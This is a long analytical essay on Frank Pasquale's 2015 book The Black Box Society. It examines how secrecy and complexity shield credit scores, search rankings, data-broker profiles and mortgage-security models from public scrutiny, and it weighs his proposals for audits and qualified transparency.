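# Frank Pasquale's The Black Box Society (2015): secret algorithms in reputation, search and finance

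## The law of secrecy and Pasquale's earlier work, to 2014

*The Black Box Society* is a 2015 book by Frank Pasquale, then a law professor at the University of Maryland. It is about the software companies use to score people, rank websites and price financial risk, and the secrecy around that software. Pasquale claims that businesses know more and more about individuals, while individuals and often regulators can learn very little about what businesses do with that knowledge. He holds the law largely responsible, because it protects commercial secrets much more than personal privacy. In the title, "black box" means both a recording device, like the one in an airplane, and a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not.

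Pasquale calls the result opacity, meaning incomprehensibility that somebody could remedy. Locks and passwords, deliberate concealment and legal duties of silence all produce it. Computer scientists often use "black box" for a different problem, in which even a model's makers may not understand why it gives the answers it does. The engineers at a credit-scoring firm could read their own formula, but outsiders could not, mostly because of law and business choices.

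### How a credit score and a search ranking are made

A credit score is a number used to predict whether a person will repay a loan. Banks, card issuers, mortgage companies and debt collectors regularly update credit bureaus, which compile the information into a credit file of each person's balances, credit limits and payment history. A scoring firm studies old files to see which features were correlated with later default, and gives each feature a weight. It then applies the weights to a new file and converts the total into a score. A lender that refuses credit gives the applicant a few reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "too many revolving accounts".

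The best-known American credit scores come from FICO, formerly Fair, Isaac & Co., and run from 300 to 850. Small differences in score can affect which loans a borrower is offered. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) reports that in 1995 the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that a loan would count as "prime" only if the borrower scored at least 660. Borrowers below that line got subprime offers.

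A search engine's programs follow links from page to page, save copies of much of the web and build an index of which pages contain each word. Ranking those pages is harder. Google's early method, PageRank, treated a link as a vote for the page it pointed to, and gave more weight to votes from pages that had themselves attracted many. Google added other signals, and by 2008 a ranking depended on hundreds of factors. In *Internet Nondiscrimination Principles for Competition Policy Online*, his testimony to a task force of the US House of Representatives, Pasquale (2008) said that traffic drops steeply from the second result down, and that a place on the later pages is worth little more to a website's owner than no place at all.

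### Trade secrets and the Monsanto case

Scoring firms and search engines protect their formulas as trade secrets. Information qualifies as a trade secret if people outside the business do not generally know it, it has economic value for that reason, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection ends if the holder tells someone who has no duty to keep it secret. To get a patent, by contrast, an inventor must publish the invention, and in return gets exclusive rights for a limited time. A trade secret has no expiry date, so a search algorithm may never enter the public domain, as Pasquale told the task force. Rivals and customers may lawfully try to work out the secret themselves, but Citron and Pasquale thought that for a credit score this would be expensive and unreliable.

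The book cites *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1984, as an example of a company using trade secrecy against a regulator. To register its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data that had cost it more than $23.6 million to develop. In 1978 Congress amended the pesticide law to let the agency disclose such data and use one company's data to evaluate a later applicant's product. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. A district court sided with the company and barred the agency from applying the new provisions.

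Pasquale misstates the outcome in his one sentence on it, which says Monsanto won a ruling that prevented the EPA from disclosing what was in its pesticides. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which helped Monsanto and later holders of secrets, but whether disclosure could be a taking depended on when the company had submitted the data. Disclosing data submitted before October 22, 1972 was not a taking, because the law had not promised confidentiality. Nor was disclosing data submitted after September 30, 1978, because Monsanto knew the new rules by then and had accepted them as a condition of registration. Disclosure could be a taking only for data submitted in the six years between, when the statute expressly guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets. Even then the remedy was money, and the Court vacated the order against the agency. The dispute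 was also not mainly about formulas. The 1978 amendments still protected manufacturing processes, unless the agency found that it had to disclose them to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

The decision is therefore more useful to a regulator than the book suggests. It allows a legislature to make disclosure a condition of a license, so long as companies know the condition in advance and it serves a legitimate public interest. It is less clear how far this applies to search engines and credit scorers, since they did not need a federal registration to sell their product. Pasquale's claim that such rulings discouraged later attempts at disclosure is better supported. In 2002 a tobacco company won a case against a state's disclosure rules for cigarette ingredients by making the same argument, that the state was taking its trade secrets.

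### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act opened

Congress had required some openness about credit files since 1970. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their files as accurate as possible. Consumers may inspect their files, dispute an entry and, if the dispute is not resolved, add a note of their own. In return, the industry got broad immunity from defamation suits, which Citron and Pasquale blame for much of the stalling that people met when they complained.

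The Act left the scoring formula secret. A 2003 amendment gave consumers the right to buy their score and up to four "key factors" behind it, but not to learn how much each factor had counted. Citron and Pasquale point out that a phrase such as "late payment" appears even for people with high scores, so it explains little. A borrower with a debt sixty days overdue could not find out whether paying it would raise their score. The firms published the rough weight of broad categories such as credit utilization, the share of available credit that a person is using, but did not say whether using 25 percent was better or worse than using 15 percent.

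Another federal rule, Regulation B, applies the ban on discrimination in lending to credit scores. It requires that the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit accurately describe the factors used in the score. Citron and Pasquale found few cases under the rule, which they attributed to the cost of a lawsuit usually exceeding what one borrower could hope to win. By 2014, therefore, Americans could correct the data used in their credit scores and see the scores, but had no right to know how the scores were calculated from the data.

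### "Federal Search Commission?" (2008)

In *Federal Search Commission?* (2008), Pasquale and Oren Bracha, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued for some public oversight of how search engines rank their results. The title alludes to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone companies.

Pasquale's testimony, which draws on the article, explains why he and Bracha doubted the usual argument against oversight, that competition will take users away from a search engine that skews its results. Users would notice if a well-known site vanished or advertisements swamped the page, but they would hardly notice a modest change in ranking, because people searching for information seldom know what the best answer would have been. If Google, after buying YouTube, gave YouTube's videos a higher authority rating than those of rival sites, nobody outside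 the company could tell whether the rating was an honest measure of popularity or a favor to a subsidiary. Even users who suspected something had few alternatives, because a new search engine faces very high fixed costs and an established one improves with every search people run on it. Users also have no reason to punish an engine for dropping a small shop that is easy to replace, since they lose almost nothing even if the shop loses its business.

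When a draft appeared, the law professor and blogger Eric Goldman objected in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines* (Goldman 2007) that the article had little evidence that search engines manipulated rankings in this way, and so might be an attack on "a non-existent practice". In an exchange that Goldman (2007) published as *Bracha Responds re. Search Engine Regulation*, Bracha conceded the gap but argued that secrecy made the evidence nearly impossible to get. Before people can bring a legal claim, they have to recognize that someone has wronged them and work out who did it, and a website owner whose site fell in the rankings could do neither with any confidence. Someone therefore had to be able to inspect how search engines worked before anyone decided whether to regulate the rankings themselves.

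This is a good argument only for inspection, because not knowing whether an abuse exists can justify looking for it but not a rule against it. Bracha more or less accepts this in his own order of steps. He and Pasquale also wanted the inspection to be limited, with a government body or a court keeping the secrets it saw confidential. Pasquale noted that Google had already given the government information about its search process in one case, where a judge found that a protective order was enough to safeguard its secrets. In *Beyond Innovation and Competition*, Pasquale (2010) turned this sort of limited disclosure into a general proposal, which he called "qualified transparency".

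The constitutional objection was harder to answer. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal court in Oklahoma held that Google's rankings were opinions fully protected by the First Amendment's free-speech clause. *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* builds on that ruling and argues that Google would be within its rights even if it did favor some results for its own reasons. This reasoning draws on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized.

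Bracha argued that search engines differ from newspapers because readers associate a newspaper with what it prints, but no more attribute a web page to Google than a phone call to the telephone company. He added that search engines call themselves conduits when they want immunity for other people's content, and cannot then claim to be editors when someone questions their rankings. He also thought the search market was far more concentrated than the press had ever been. Goldman answered that the public would soon see search engines as active mediators, and the distinction would then no longer hold. He was also unpersuaded by the point about concentration, since many newspapers had faced little local competition in the 1970s.

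Goldman seems right about the first point, since a constitutional rule is fragile if it depends on what users happen to believe about Google. The charge of inconsistency is also legally weaker than it sounds, because Section 230, the main American immunity for online services, does not require them to be passive. The Nation's *For a Public Search Engine* quotes a simpler reply from Pasquale, who accepts that search results communicate something but says that "even protected communication isn't totally deregulated". That reply best fits the more modest part of the proposal, because a duty to allow inspection burdens speech much less than a duty to rank pages in a certain way. Courts have remained unreceptive to the larger part. *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)* (2026) describes a case in which a court refused to treat Google Search as a common carrier, a business that must serve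 all comers on equal terms, and called Ohio's lawsuit an attempt to regulate speech.

By the 2008 hearing, Pasquale no longer treated search as a special case. His testimony compares Google's algorithm with FICO's, links both to the opaque mortgage securities then harming the financial markets, and already uses the phrase "black box society" to describe what they had in common.

### "The Scored Society" (2014)

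Six years later Pasquale wrote at length about credit scoring with Danielle Keats Citron, a colleague at Maryland. They argued that credit scores are opaque, produce arbitrary results, and disadvantage women and minorities.

Citron and Pasquale's main evidence that credit scores are arbitrary is a study of 500,000 credit files, in which 29 percent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three national bureaus. With a gap of that size, the same person could score 640 with one bureau and 690 with another, on either side of the cutoff for a prime mortgage. The figure came from a 2006 article, so it was already dated when they used it. They infer that a substantial share of the assessments must be arbitrary, unless the bureaus had different, undisclosed aims.

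The inference is questionable because each bureau keeps its own file, and a lender may report to one and not another, so a single formula can give three different results for one person. According to a footnote in the article, 70 percent of the spread remained when the bureaus adopted a shared scoring system, VantageScore. Most of the disagreement therefore probably came from the files, the part of the process that the 1970 Act had already opened. The study shows that a borrower's treatment could depend on which bureau the lender happened to ask, but it provides much less evidence about whether the secret formula was bad.

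Their other evidence varies in strength. One homeowner reportedly lost 40 points after asking a mortgage company to prove that it held the loan, but Citron and Pasquale admit that a critic could dismiss any such case as an outlier. A 2008 lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, is stronger evidence. The FTC sued a credit card company that had cut customers' credit on the basis of an undisclosed model, which marked people down for using their cards to pay for things like personal counseling. On discrimination, they cite a case against the insurer Allstate, whose credit scoring, according to the plaintiffs, had harmed about five million African-American and Hispanic customers. Allstate settled and agreed to let the plaintiffs' experts criticize and refine its future models. Citron and Pasquale also describe a loop that would be hard to see from outside,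 in which a low score makes borrowing more expensive, the loans become harder to repay, and the missed payments then appear to confirm the score.

Their remedy borrows from due process, the principle that government must give people notice and a hearing before it acts against them. They do not claim that the Constitution binds FICO, which is a private company. They want its underlying values to apply anyway, and they attach different rights to different stages of scoring:

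| Stage | What Citron and Pasquale propose |
|---|---|
| Gathering data | Rights to inspect, correct and dispute the data and to learn its sources, against any firm with data on more than 2,000 people |
| Calculating the score | Public calculations as the norm, with closed expert review where a trade secret deserves protection |
| Passing the score on | Notice to the person scored |
| Using the score | Licensing and audits in sensitive fields such as employment, insurance and health care |

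The FTC would do much of the checking. Its technologists would see the data, the source code and the programmers' notes, and would run invented cases through the system to look for bias, usually at regular intervals. The FTC would then publish its assessment. Citron and Pasquale thought the agency could begin without a new statute, because it already had power over "unfair" practices, meaning those that cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits.

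For individuals, Citron and Pasquale propose that every scoring system keep an audit trail of the correlations and inferences behind each score. If the firm insisted on secrecy, a neutral expert could read the record on the person's behalf. They also suggest software that would let people see how a choice might affect their score before they made it. Someone with an overdue bill could see whether paying sixty days late would lower their score by five points or a hundred, and decide whether an expensive payday loan was worth it. Scorers might object that their formulas change too often for such forecasts. Citron and Pasquale answer that they could at least use old versions of the formulas. Canada already offered something similar to would-be immigrants, who could enter their age, languages and degrees in an online test and see roughly how they would fare.

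The industry's standard objection is that people will game a formula they can see. Citron and Pasquale partly agree. If borrowers knew that four credit accounts were the ideal number, desperate ones would make sure to have four, and the number would no longer indicate good credit. But they reply that most signs of good credit are much harder to fake than the links website owners use to try to fool search engines, and that gaming is in any case no reason to keep the formula from a regulator sworn to confidentiality. The second reply is stronger because it holds even if they are wrong about how easily borrowers could cheat.

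Citron and Pasquale had a weaker answer for scores that nobody had heard of. Data brokers, which gather and sell personal data, also rated people on matters other than credit, so the 1970 Act did not cover those ratings. Citron and Pasquale believed the FTC could order companies to reveal such scores, but acknowledged that the agency would have trouble finding them.

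## The book's case in 2015: reputation, search and finance

### The one-way mirror

Citron and Pasquale's plan was weakest on scores that nobody had heard of, and these scores are close to the center of the book. On page 9 Pasquale compares the imbalance of knowledge between companies and the public to a one-way mirror. He argues that the two sides do not have roughly equal protection, even though a bank keeps its customers' records confidential along with its own.

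Pasquale also argues that businesses create some of the ignorance about financial markets on purpose, and that if they do so to avoid regulation, the ignorance is a poor argument for deregulating them. He is answering economists such as Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, who held that nobody, regulators included, can get more than a glimpse of how modern financial markets work. Friedrich Hayek had called this kind of limit the "knowledge problem" and considered it a barrier to even well-meant government intervention. Near the end of the book, Pasquale adds that the state helps businesses keep secrets, because a prediction about who will repay a loan is valuable only while it is exclusive, and it stays exclusive only because the law acts against people who disclose it.

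Pasquale describes three means of concealment on pages 6 and 7. Real secrecy is a practical barrier, such as a locked door or a password. Legal secrecy is a duty to keep information secret, such as a bank employee's duty not to tell friends a customer's balance. Obfuscation is deliberate concealment after secrecy has failed, as when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages so that the investigator wastes time looking for the few that matter.

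Pasquale thinks secrecy matters more in technology companies and complexity more in banks. Google's engineers work on a closed system, the company's own copies of the web, and the people who run Facebook's and Twitter's feeds also work with a fixed body of posts. Outsiders fail to understand the results mainly because the company and the law keep them out, though the scale of the data adds to the difficulty. But an investment prospectus may run to hundreds of pages and refer to other documents, which sometimes contradict it and refer to still more documents. A reader could have every page and still not know what the investment was worth. Disclosure rules can make this worse, because financiers may respond with more complicated transactions.

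The contrast between secrecy and complexity is too neat, since a closed system can also be very complicated. But it matters for judging the book's examples, because inspection works well against secrecy and less well against complexity. If somebody simply lied, existing fraud law may be enough.

### Reputation: data that changes its use

Chapter 2 is about what Pasquale calls "runaway data". A company records data about a person for one purpose, then sells or reuses it for another. An analyst finds that the data correlates with something a business cares about, and the correlation becomes a score. Whoever buys the score may treat it as a fact about the person, who has no chance to explain the original record. For example, an analytics firm can rate someone as an "unreliable" worker without telling them.

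Even where people had a right to object, it could do little for them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act let borrowers dispute errors in their credit files, but Pasquale describes credit-bureau dispute agents who were given ninety cases a day, or a little over five minutes per case in an eight-hour day with no breaks. That was enough time to pass the complaint to the lender that had supplied the entry, but hardly enough to weigh evidence. The borrower could see the entry and often knew exactly what was wrong with it, so this is a weak example of a black box. The problem was that bureaus earned their money mainly from lenders and had little reason to spend it on borrowers' complaints.

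Target, the American retail chain, is a better example of data being put to a new use. Duhigg (2012), in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, described how the company predicted which customers were pregnant. New parents change their shopping habits, and Target wanted to reach them before its competitors did, ideally in the second trimester. It already gave each shopper a code, called a Guest ID, linked to their card payments, coupons, refunds and website visits. It could also buy data such as a shopper's job history or a record of bankruptcy.

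Andrew Pole, a Target statistician, started with women who had joined the store's baby-shower registry and given their due dates, so he could compare what they bought with how far along they were. Around the start of the second trimester they bought more unscented lotion, and sometime in the first 20 weeks many stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc. Pole found about 25 products that together let him give any shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date. He then scored every regular female shopper in the national database and got a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

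When Target tested mailings on a small random sample from the list, some women reacted badly. The company began putting the baby products next to items such as lawn mowers and wineglasses so that the selection looked random. An executive told Duhigg that women used the coupons as long as they did not think anyone had spied on them.

The best-known part of the story is the least certain. According to Duhigg, a man near Minneapolis complained to a store that it had sent his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes, then apologized when he learned that she was pregnant. Duhigg heard this from an employee who had taken part in the conversation, but his account doesn't show that Pole's model had identified her. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, reports that Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to speak at a conference in 2010, doubted the story because he thought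 a disguised mailer would not have caught the father's attention. But Target may have sent this mailer before it began disguising them. Piatetsky also suggests that Target could have put her in the wrong marketing group by accident.

The statistician Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky quotes, gave a more ordinary explanation for the mixed coupons, that many of the women who received them were not pregnant. A Target employee gave Duhigg the example of an imaginary shopper with an 87 percent chance of being pregnant. Even if that figure were exactly right, 13 of every 100 women like her would not be pregnant.

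The case shows secrecy even without the teenager. The lawn mowers are a simple form of obfuscation aimed at customers, while the 30 million pages are aimed at an investigator. But the secrecy came late. Pole had explained the project at Siegel's conference, where nobody seemed to mind, and the video was free to watch online. When Duhigg took an interest, Target told Pole to stop talking to him. It also told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies, but would not identify any.

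The book's third example came from an outsider who tested a system by its outputs. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), the Harvard computer scientist Latanya Sweeney studied the ads that appeared when someone searched for a person's name. She had found that searching for her own name brought up an ad suggesting she had an arrest record. The advertiser, a seller of public records called Instant Checkmate, had no such record for her. Searches for three women called Jill brought up neutral ads from the same company, although it did have arrest records under those names.

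To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney took first names that earlier researchers had found to be much more common among either black or white babies. She then collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names, from professional websites and a people-search site. Photographs, where she could find them, mostly confirmed the association. In September and October 2012 she searched for each full name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried ads supplied by Google, and cleared the browser's history each time. These were the results for Instant Checkmate's ads:

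| Site | Type of first name | Ads shown | Share suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 60% |
| Reuters.com | White-identifying | 638 | 48% |
| Google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 92% |
| Google.com | White-identifying | 66 | 80% |

Both differences were statistically significant. The percentages understate the gap on Google.com, where the company's ads hardly appeared for white-identifying names, even though Sweeney searched for 1,349 of them and only 835 black-identifying names. There were exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name that drew arrest ads 81 percent of the time on Reuters.com. Her test probably overstates the certainty of the result because it treats every ad as independent, while people with the same first name may have drawn similar ads for reasons unrelated to race.

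Sweeney did not claim to know the cause. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest ads for black-identifying names, but the company told her that it had not, and that it gave Google the same text for groups of last names. Or the cause might have been the public's clicks. An advertiser could give Google several versions of an ad, and Google's system at first treated them as equally likely to attract clicks, then gradually favored the version that people clicked most. If people clicked on arrest ads more often when the name sounded black, the system would have learned to repeat their prejudice.

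Of the reputation cases, this one best supports Pasquale's claim about secrecy. An outsider could prove that the pattern existed but could not explain it, because the click records and the advertiser's instructions were private. Publishing the algorithm would not have been enough to explain it, because a rule that favors the most-clicked ad looks harmless without the click records.

### Search: spam control or an attack on a rival

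Search engines have to demote some websites because many site owners try to trick the ranking software, which would leave users with useless results. Demotion can also harm a competitor, and Bracha and Pasquale had already argued that outsiders cannot tell this apart from legitimate enforcement. The rules themselves leave room for doubt. Google's guidelines warned against "cloaking", or showing a search engine different content from what users see, yet Google did not penalize The Wall Street Journal for doing this with articles behind its paywall.

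Foundem, a British price-comparison site, is the book's main example. It was a "vertical" search engine, meaning that it searched for only one kind of thing, products for sale. *Web Search*, an online textbook chapter, reports that Google began penalizing Foundem in 2006 and that the site's traffic and business fell sharply for three and a half years. Google had its own price-comparison service, so it had a motive to hold Foundem back. But many people regarded vertical search sites as spam because they mostly repeat information from other pages.

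The Register (2009) compared Foundem with Google's published standards for advertisers, which affected the "quality score" of their ads. Those standards favored original content and pages that led straight to a seller, whereas Foundem gathered results from several searches on one page. Adam Raff, Foundem's co-founder, replied that this was like criticizing a library for not writing its own books. The Register concluded that the guidelines in effect banned vertical search, and found it puzzling that Google had raised Foundem's score again. Foundem had waited a long time for this reversal, which is hard to explain if the penalty was right.

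This is a clear case of secrecy, since Google's records could have shown why it imposed the penalty and whether it held its own service to the same standard. The secrecy does not prove bad faith. The FTC, which could demand internal documents, ended its investigation of search bias in January 2013 without bringing a case, and said that Google had made the changes in question mainly to improve its results. In *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust*, Pasquale complained that the agency had failed to explain its inaction, which left a second decision opaque to the public. The European Commission, to which Foundem had complained, had not yet ruled when the book came out.

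Pasquale's argument also covers social networks, which decide what many people see without a search. In 2011, supporters of Occupy Wall Street, a protest movement against economic inequality, noticed that #OccupyWallStreet was missing from Twitter's list of trending topics, although many people were using the hashtag. Some suspected censorship. Twitter explained that the list measured how suddenly a topic had become popular, not how popular it was. In an invented example, a phrase that jumps from 100 posts an hour to 5,000 could make the list ahead of one that has stayed at 20,000 for a week.

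That explanation is believable, because the protest had grown gradually. Twitter still kept the formula secret, and users had only its word for how the formula worked. But the secrecy was partial, because posts were public and a researcher could count them to check whether the list matched the company's description. A rule that favors novelty also has political effects, even if nobody intends them, since it gives a short scandal an advantage over a long campaign.

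Pasquale's example for Facebook is a message that encouraged people to vote in the 2010 congressional elections, which he credits with raising turnout by 0.39 percent. The figure comes from *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) and needs some qualification. Facebook randomly divided its adult American users into three groups on election day. About 60 million saw a message with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had clicked it. About 611,000 saw the same message without the friends, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers checked 6.3 million users against public voting records.

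Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' faces than among those who saw no message. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The message without faces had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues attribute about 60,000 extra votes to the message directly and another 280,000 to its influence on the close friends of people who saw it.

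Small effects can still decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If the direct effect were the same everywhere, a company could produce that many votes by showing the message only to about 138,000 supporters of one candidate. Voters would have trouble noticing, because each would see an ordinary reminder. In 2010 Facebook chose the groups at random rather than by political support, and the results appeared in a scientific journal. Its users did take part "unwittingly", according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*. The case therefore shows that a company could secretly influence an election, but provides no evidence that one had.

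### Finance: models that made bad loans look safe

Chapter 4 covers the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Lenders sold their mortgages to banks, which combined thousands of them into pools and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The banks divided each pool into layers. Investors in the bottom layer took the first losses in exchange for higher returns, while those in the top layer lost money only if very many borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies used statistical models to estimate how likely such losses were and gave many top layers their highest grade.

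A simplified example with invented numbers shows what could go wrong. Suppose a pool has 1,000 loans, each with a 2 percent chance of default, and one borrower's default doesn't make any other more likely. On average 20 loans default, and more than 30 default only about 1 percent of the time. If the lower layers absorb the first 50 defaults, the top layer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of losing anything.

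Now suppose house prices fall everywhere. Borrowers in trouble can no longer sell or refinance, the default rate rises to 10 percent across all the loans at once, and about 100 of them fail. If such a fall has a 5 percent chance of happening, the expected number of failures rises only from 20 to 24, but the top layer's chance of a loss goes from almost nothing to about 5 percent. A model can therefore badly underestimate the investment's risk even when it is nearly right about the average loan. The real models allowed for some connection between defaults, but far too little.

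Secrecy was only part of this failure. The rating agencies shared their models with the banks that built the securities, and the banks used them to design pools that barely earned the top grade. This supports the credit scorers' warning that people will game a formula they can see, although the agencies had shown this one to the sellers and not the public. The main error was a bad assumption about house prices, which many insiders shared. Pasquale also cites Amar Bhidé, a professor at Tufts University, who thought national lending formulas ignored local knowledge. A loan officer in Phoenix would be more likely to recognize a dubious local applicant than a manager hundreds of miles away, and a bank that kept its loans would have a reason to care whether the applicant repaid.

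Some of the loans were also fraudulent. If a broker invents an income for a borrower, even a perfect model will give the wrong answer, and the lie is illegal whether or not the model is public. Pasquale argues that the other problems made fraud easier to hide. He quotes John Gapper of the Financial Times, who wrote that opacity and complexity had "let deception, overpricing and ultimately fraud flourish". That seems right, but it makes secrecy a contributing cause of the crisis, not the main one.

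Complexity also affected the banks' own accounts. A bank usually values a security at its current market price. When hardly anyone is trading it, the bank may instead calculate a value from its own assumptions, a practice called marking to model. Imagine a bank that owes $90 million and whose only assets are mortgage securities with a face value of $100 million. If the bank assumes a loss of 2 percent of face value, it is worth $8 million on paper, but if it assumes 15 percent, it is insolvent by $5 million.

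A bank has to estimate the value of an asset that has no market price, so marking to model is not fraud unless the bank chooses assumptions it knows to be false. But the bank has a reason to be optimistic, and an investor who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether the estimate is honest. The book's two explanations, complexity and secrecy, both apply here, because complexity makes the model necessary and secrecy hides its assumptions.

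The insurance company AIG had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. One of its units sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller covers the loss if a particular bond or loan defaults. The swaps worked much like insurance, but regulators did not treat them that way, so AIG did not have to set aside the usual reserves. Many of its swaps covered the top layers of mortgage pools, which the models had rated as almost free of risk.

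AIG's model estimated how many of the underlying loans would eventually default. But many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as security if the investments lost market value or if AIG's own credit rating fell. This was the more urgent danger, because the company could run out of money long before the loans defaulted. From 2007 it argued with Goldman Sachs, one of its largest customers, over what the investments were worth and how much cash it owed. When rating agencies downgraded AIG in September 2008, it could not meet the new demands for cash, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion.

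This case involved secrecy, because the swaps were private contracts and no regulator or rival could easily add up how much AIG had promised. Public totals might have warned AIG's customers that it could not pay them all. But AIG misjudged the contracts even though it had them in its own files, and disclosure alone would not have prevented that failure of understanding. Fraud is the weakest explanation, since federal prosecutors investigated the unit's executives and closed the case in 2010 without charges.

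The Federal Reserve then kept key terms of its wider rescue of the financial system secret. Pasquale notes on page 5 that journalists did not uncover the rescue's full scale until late 2011, more than a year after Congress passed its main banking reform.

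## The book's remedies and the scholarly replies

### Who sees the secret, and when

The delay in uncovering the Federal Reserve's rescue shows why the timing of disclosure matters. In chapter 5, Pasquale wants the law to settle how much a company must reveal, to whom, and when. His general answer, on the last page of the book, is that important decisions about finance and communication should become intelligible "soon, to independent reviewers", and over years or decades become part of a public record.

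Pasquale had worked out the role of reviewers in his 2010 proposal for qualified transparency, which would let specialists see a company's methods in confidence. He suggested a new body, the Internet Intermediary Regulatory Council, to examine search engines and internet providers on behalf of the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). He left open whether it should be public or private. He modeled it on the American advertising industry's own review body, which asks advertisers for evidence of their claims and can refer them to the FTC if they refuse to change an ad. More than 95 percent of the advertisers it reviewed complied, and one referral ended in an $83 million judgment against a weight-loss company.

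A case in the article shows what the council might have done. Dan Savage's website, Sourcetool, relied on visitors from Google until Google cut off much of that traffic in the summer of 2006. Google told Savage that the site's "landing page quality" was low. He spent several hundred thousand dollars on some of the changes it suggested, but nothing improved. His company sued under antitrust law in 2009, but the court dismissed the suit because of a contract clause about where such disputes could be heard, so it never examined why Google had demoted the site.

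Under Pasquale's plan, Savage could have complained to the council. Its experts would have studied Google's records together in a "reading room" for several days, without taking them away. They might have checked when the site's rating changed, which rule changed it, and whether Google applied that rule to similar sites, including its own. If the rule was a general one against poor pages, the council could have told Savage so without naming the signals behind it. If Google seemed to be punishing a rival, the council could have referred the case to the FTC, and a court could have asked precise questions of people who already understood the system. Pasquale wanted continuous monitoring because companies may not keep old data, and regulators who start learning only after a dispute begins are usually too late.

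Savage would have learned whether Google had treated him fairly, but not necessarily how to repair his site. He would also have had to trust the experts. Pasquale's precedent is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the US government's surveillance requests in secret. The court shows that reviewers can handle sensitive information safely, but it is an awkward model for accountability. Leaked documents revealed in 2013 that it had approved the collection of millions of Americans' phone records. A reviewer who works in secret and hears mainly from one side may become lenient, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. In a footnote, Pasquale cites a similar doubt from research on voting-machine software, but he does not resolve it.

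### Limits, penalties and public alternatives

In the book, Pasquale extends inspection to data brokers. In Joseph and Pasquale (2014), *Interview on the Black Box Society*, he complained that brokers could invade almost every part of a person's privacy, then cite trade secrecy when asked where they got the data or to whom they sold it. Audits would reveal this, and an audit trail would let an inspector trace a false entry to its source and its buyers. Pasquale notes that something similar already happens in health care, where regulators hire technically skilled contractors to look for fraud.

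Some of his other proposals would bind a company even if it disclosed everything. He would forbid large firms to fire people or deny them credit or insurance because they are sick, or because a secret score based on signs of illness marks them as a risk. If a factor is suspect but not bad enough to ban, the law could cap its weight. In the book's example, "time since last job" could count for at most 15 percent of a hiring score. An inspector could check this easily, but an employer could evade it by adding a factor such as recent references, which people who have been out of work for years often lack.

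In finance, Pasquale wants regulators to limit complexity unless it makes the market substantially more efficient. He suggests that a transaction too complex to explain to outsiders may be too complex to allow. This limit is his best answer to the 30-page or 300-page prospectus that nobody can follow, because it does not depend on anyone reading the prospectus. But somebody would have to decide which outsiders must understand the transaction, and a contract can be easy to explain and still be dangerous, as AIG's swaps were.

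These rules would matter little if breaking them were cheap. In 2012 the FTC fined Google $22.5 million, then a record, for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Pasquale points out that this was about four hours of Google's revenue, which is right, since the company took in $50 billion a year, or about $5.7 million an hour. He also mentions the $25,000 the FCC fined Google for failing to cooperate with an investigation into data collected by its Street View cars. That fine is more worrying for his own plan, because a company can treat inspection as optional if refusing to cooperate costs so little.

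Pasquale blames secrecy for much of this, since "people can't be outraged at what they can't understand". Secrecy explains only part of it, because newspapers reported both fines. The FTC also generally could not fine a company for a first deceptive act, and it could fine Google only because the company had violated an earlier settlement. More disclosure would not have given the agency the power to fine first offenses, but a new statute could have.

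The most ambitious proposal is for public options, which are government-backed services that people could use instead of private ones. In the interview with Joseph, Pasquale suggests starting with search engines, banking and credit scores. A public credit score is the easiest to imagine, because the government could publish the formula and let lenders decide whether to use it. A public search engine would be harder. It would attract the same spammers as Google and have to keep some of its methods secret too, and a government that ranks websites creates free-speech problems.

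Pasquale admits that his reforms would slow things down and that customers would probably pay some of the cost. Software can act on a copyright complaint in milliseconds, for example, while a person needs much longer to judge whether a website's use of the material was fair. He answers predictions of job losses by saying that accountability could just as plausibly create jobs. That does little to address the objection about cost, since the new reviewers' wages would be part of it. The better argument is that errors are also expensive, and the people they harm pay for them instead of the company.

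### Gaming and discrimination

Pasquale replies to the gaming objection, as he and Citron did for credit scores, that it does not justify hiding a formula from regulators. In 2010 he explained why some secrecy from the public may still be necessary. Website owners, unlike molecules, change their behavior when someone publishes a description of it, so complete openness could start an arms race between Google and spammers. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* similarly argues that different audiences can receive different information, starting with basic figures on outcomes. These figures would be of little use to spammers and may be more useful to the public than the formula.

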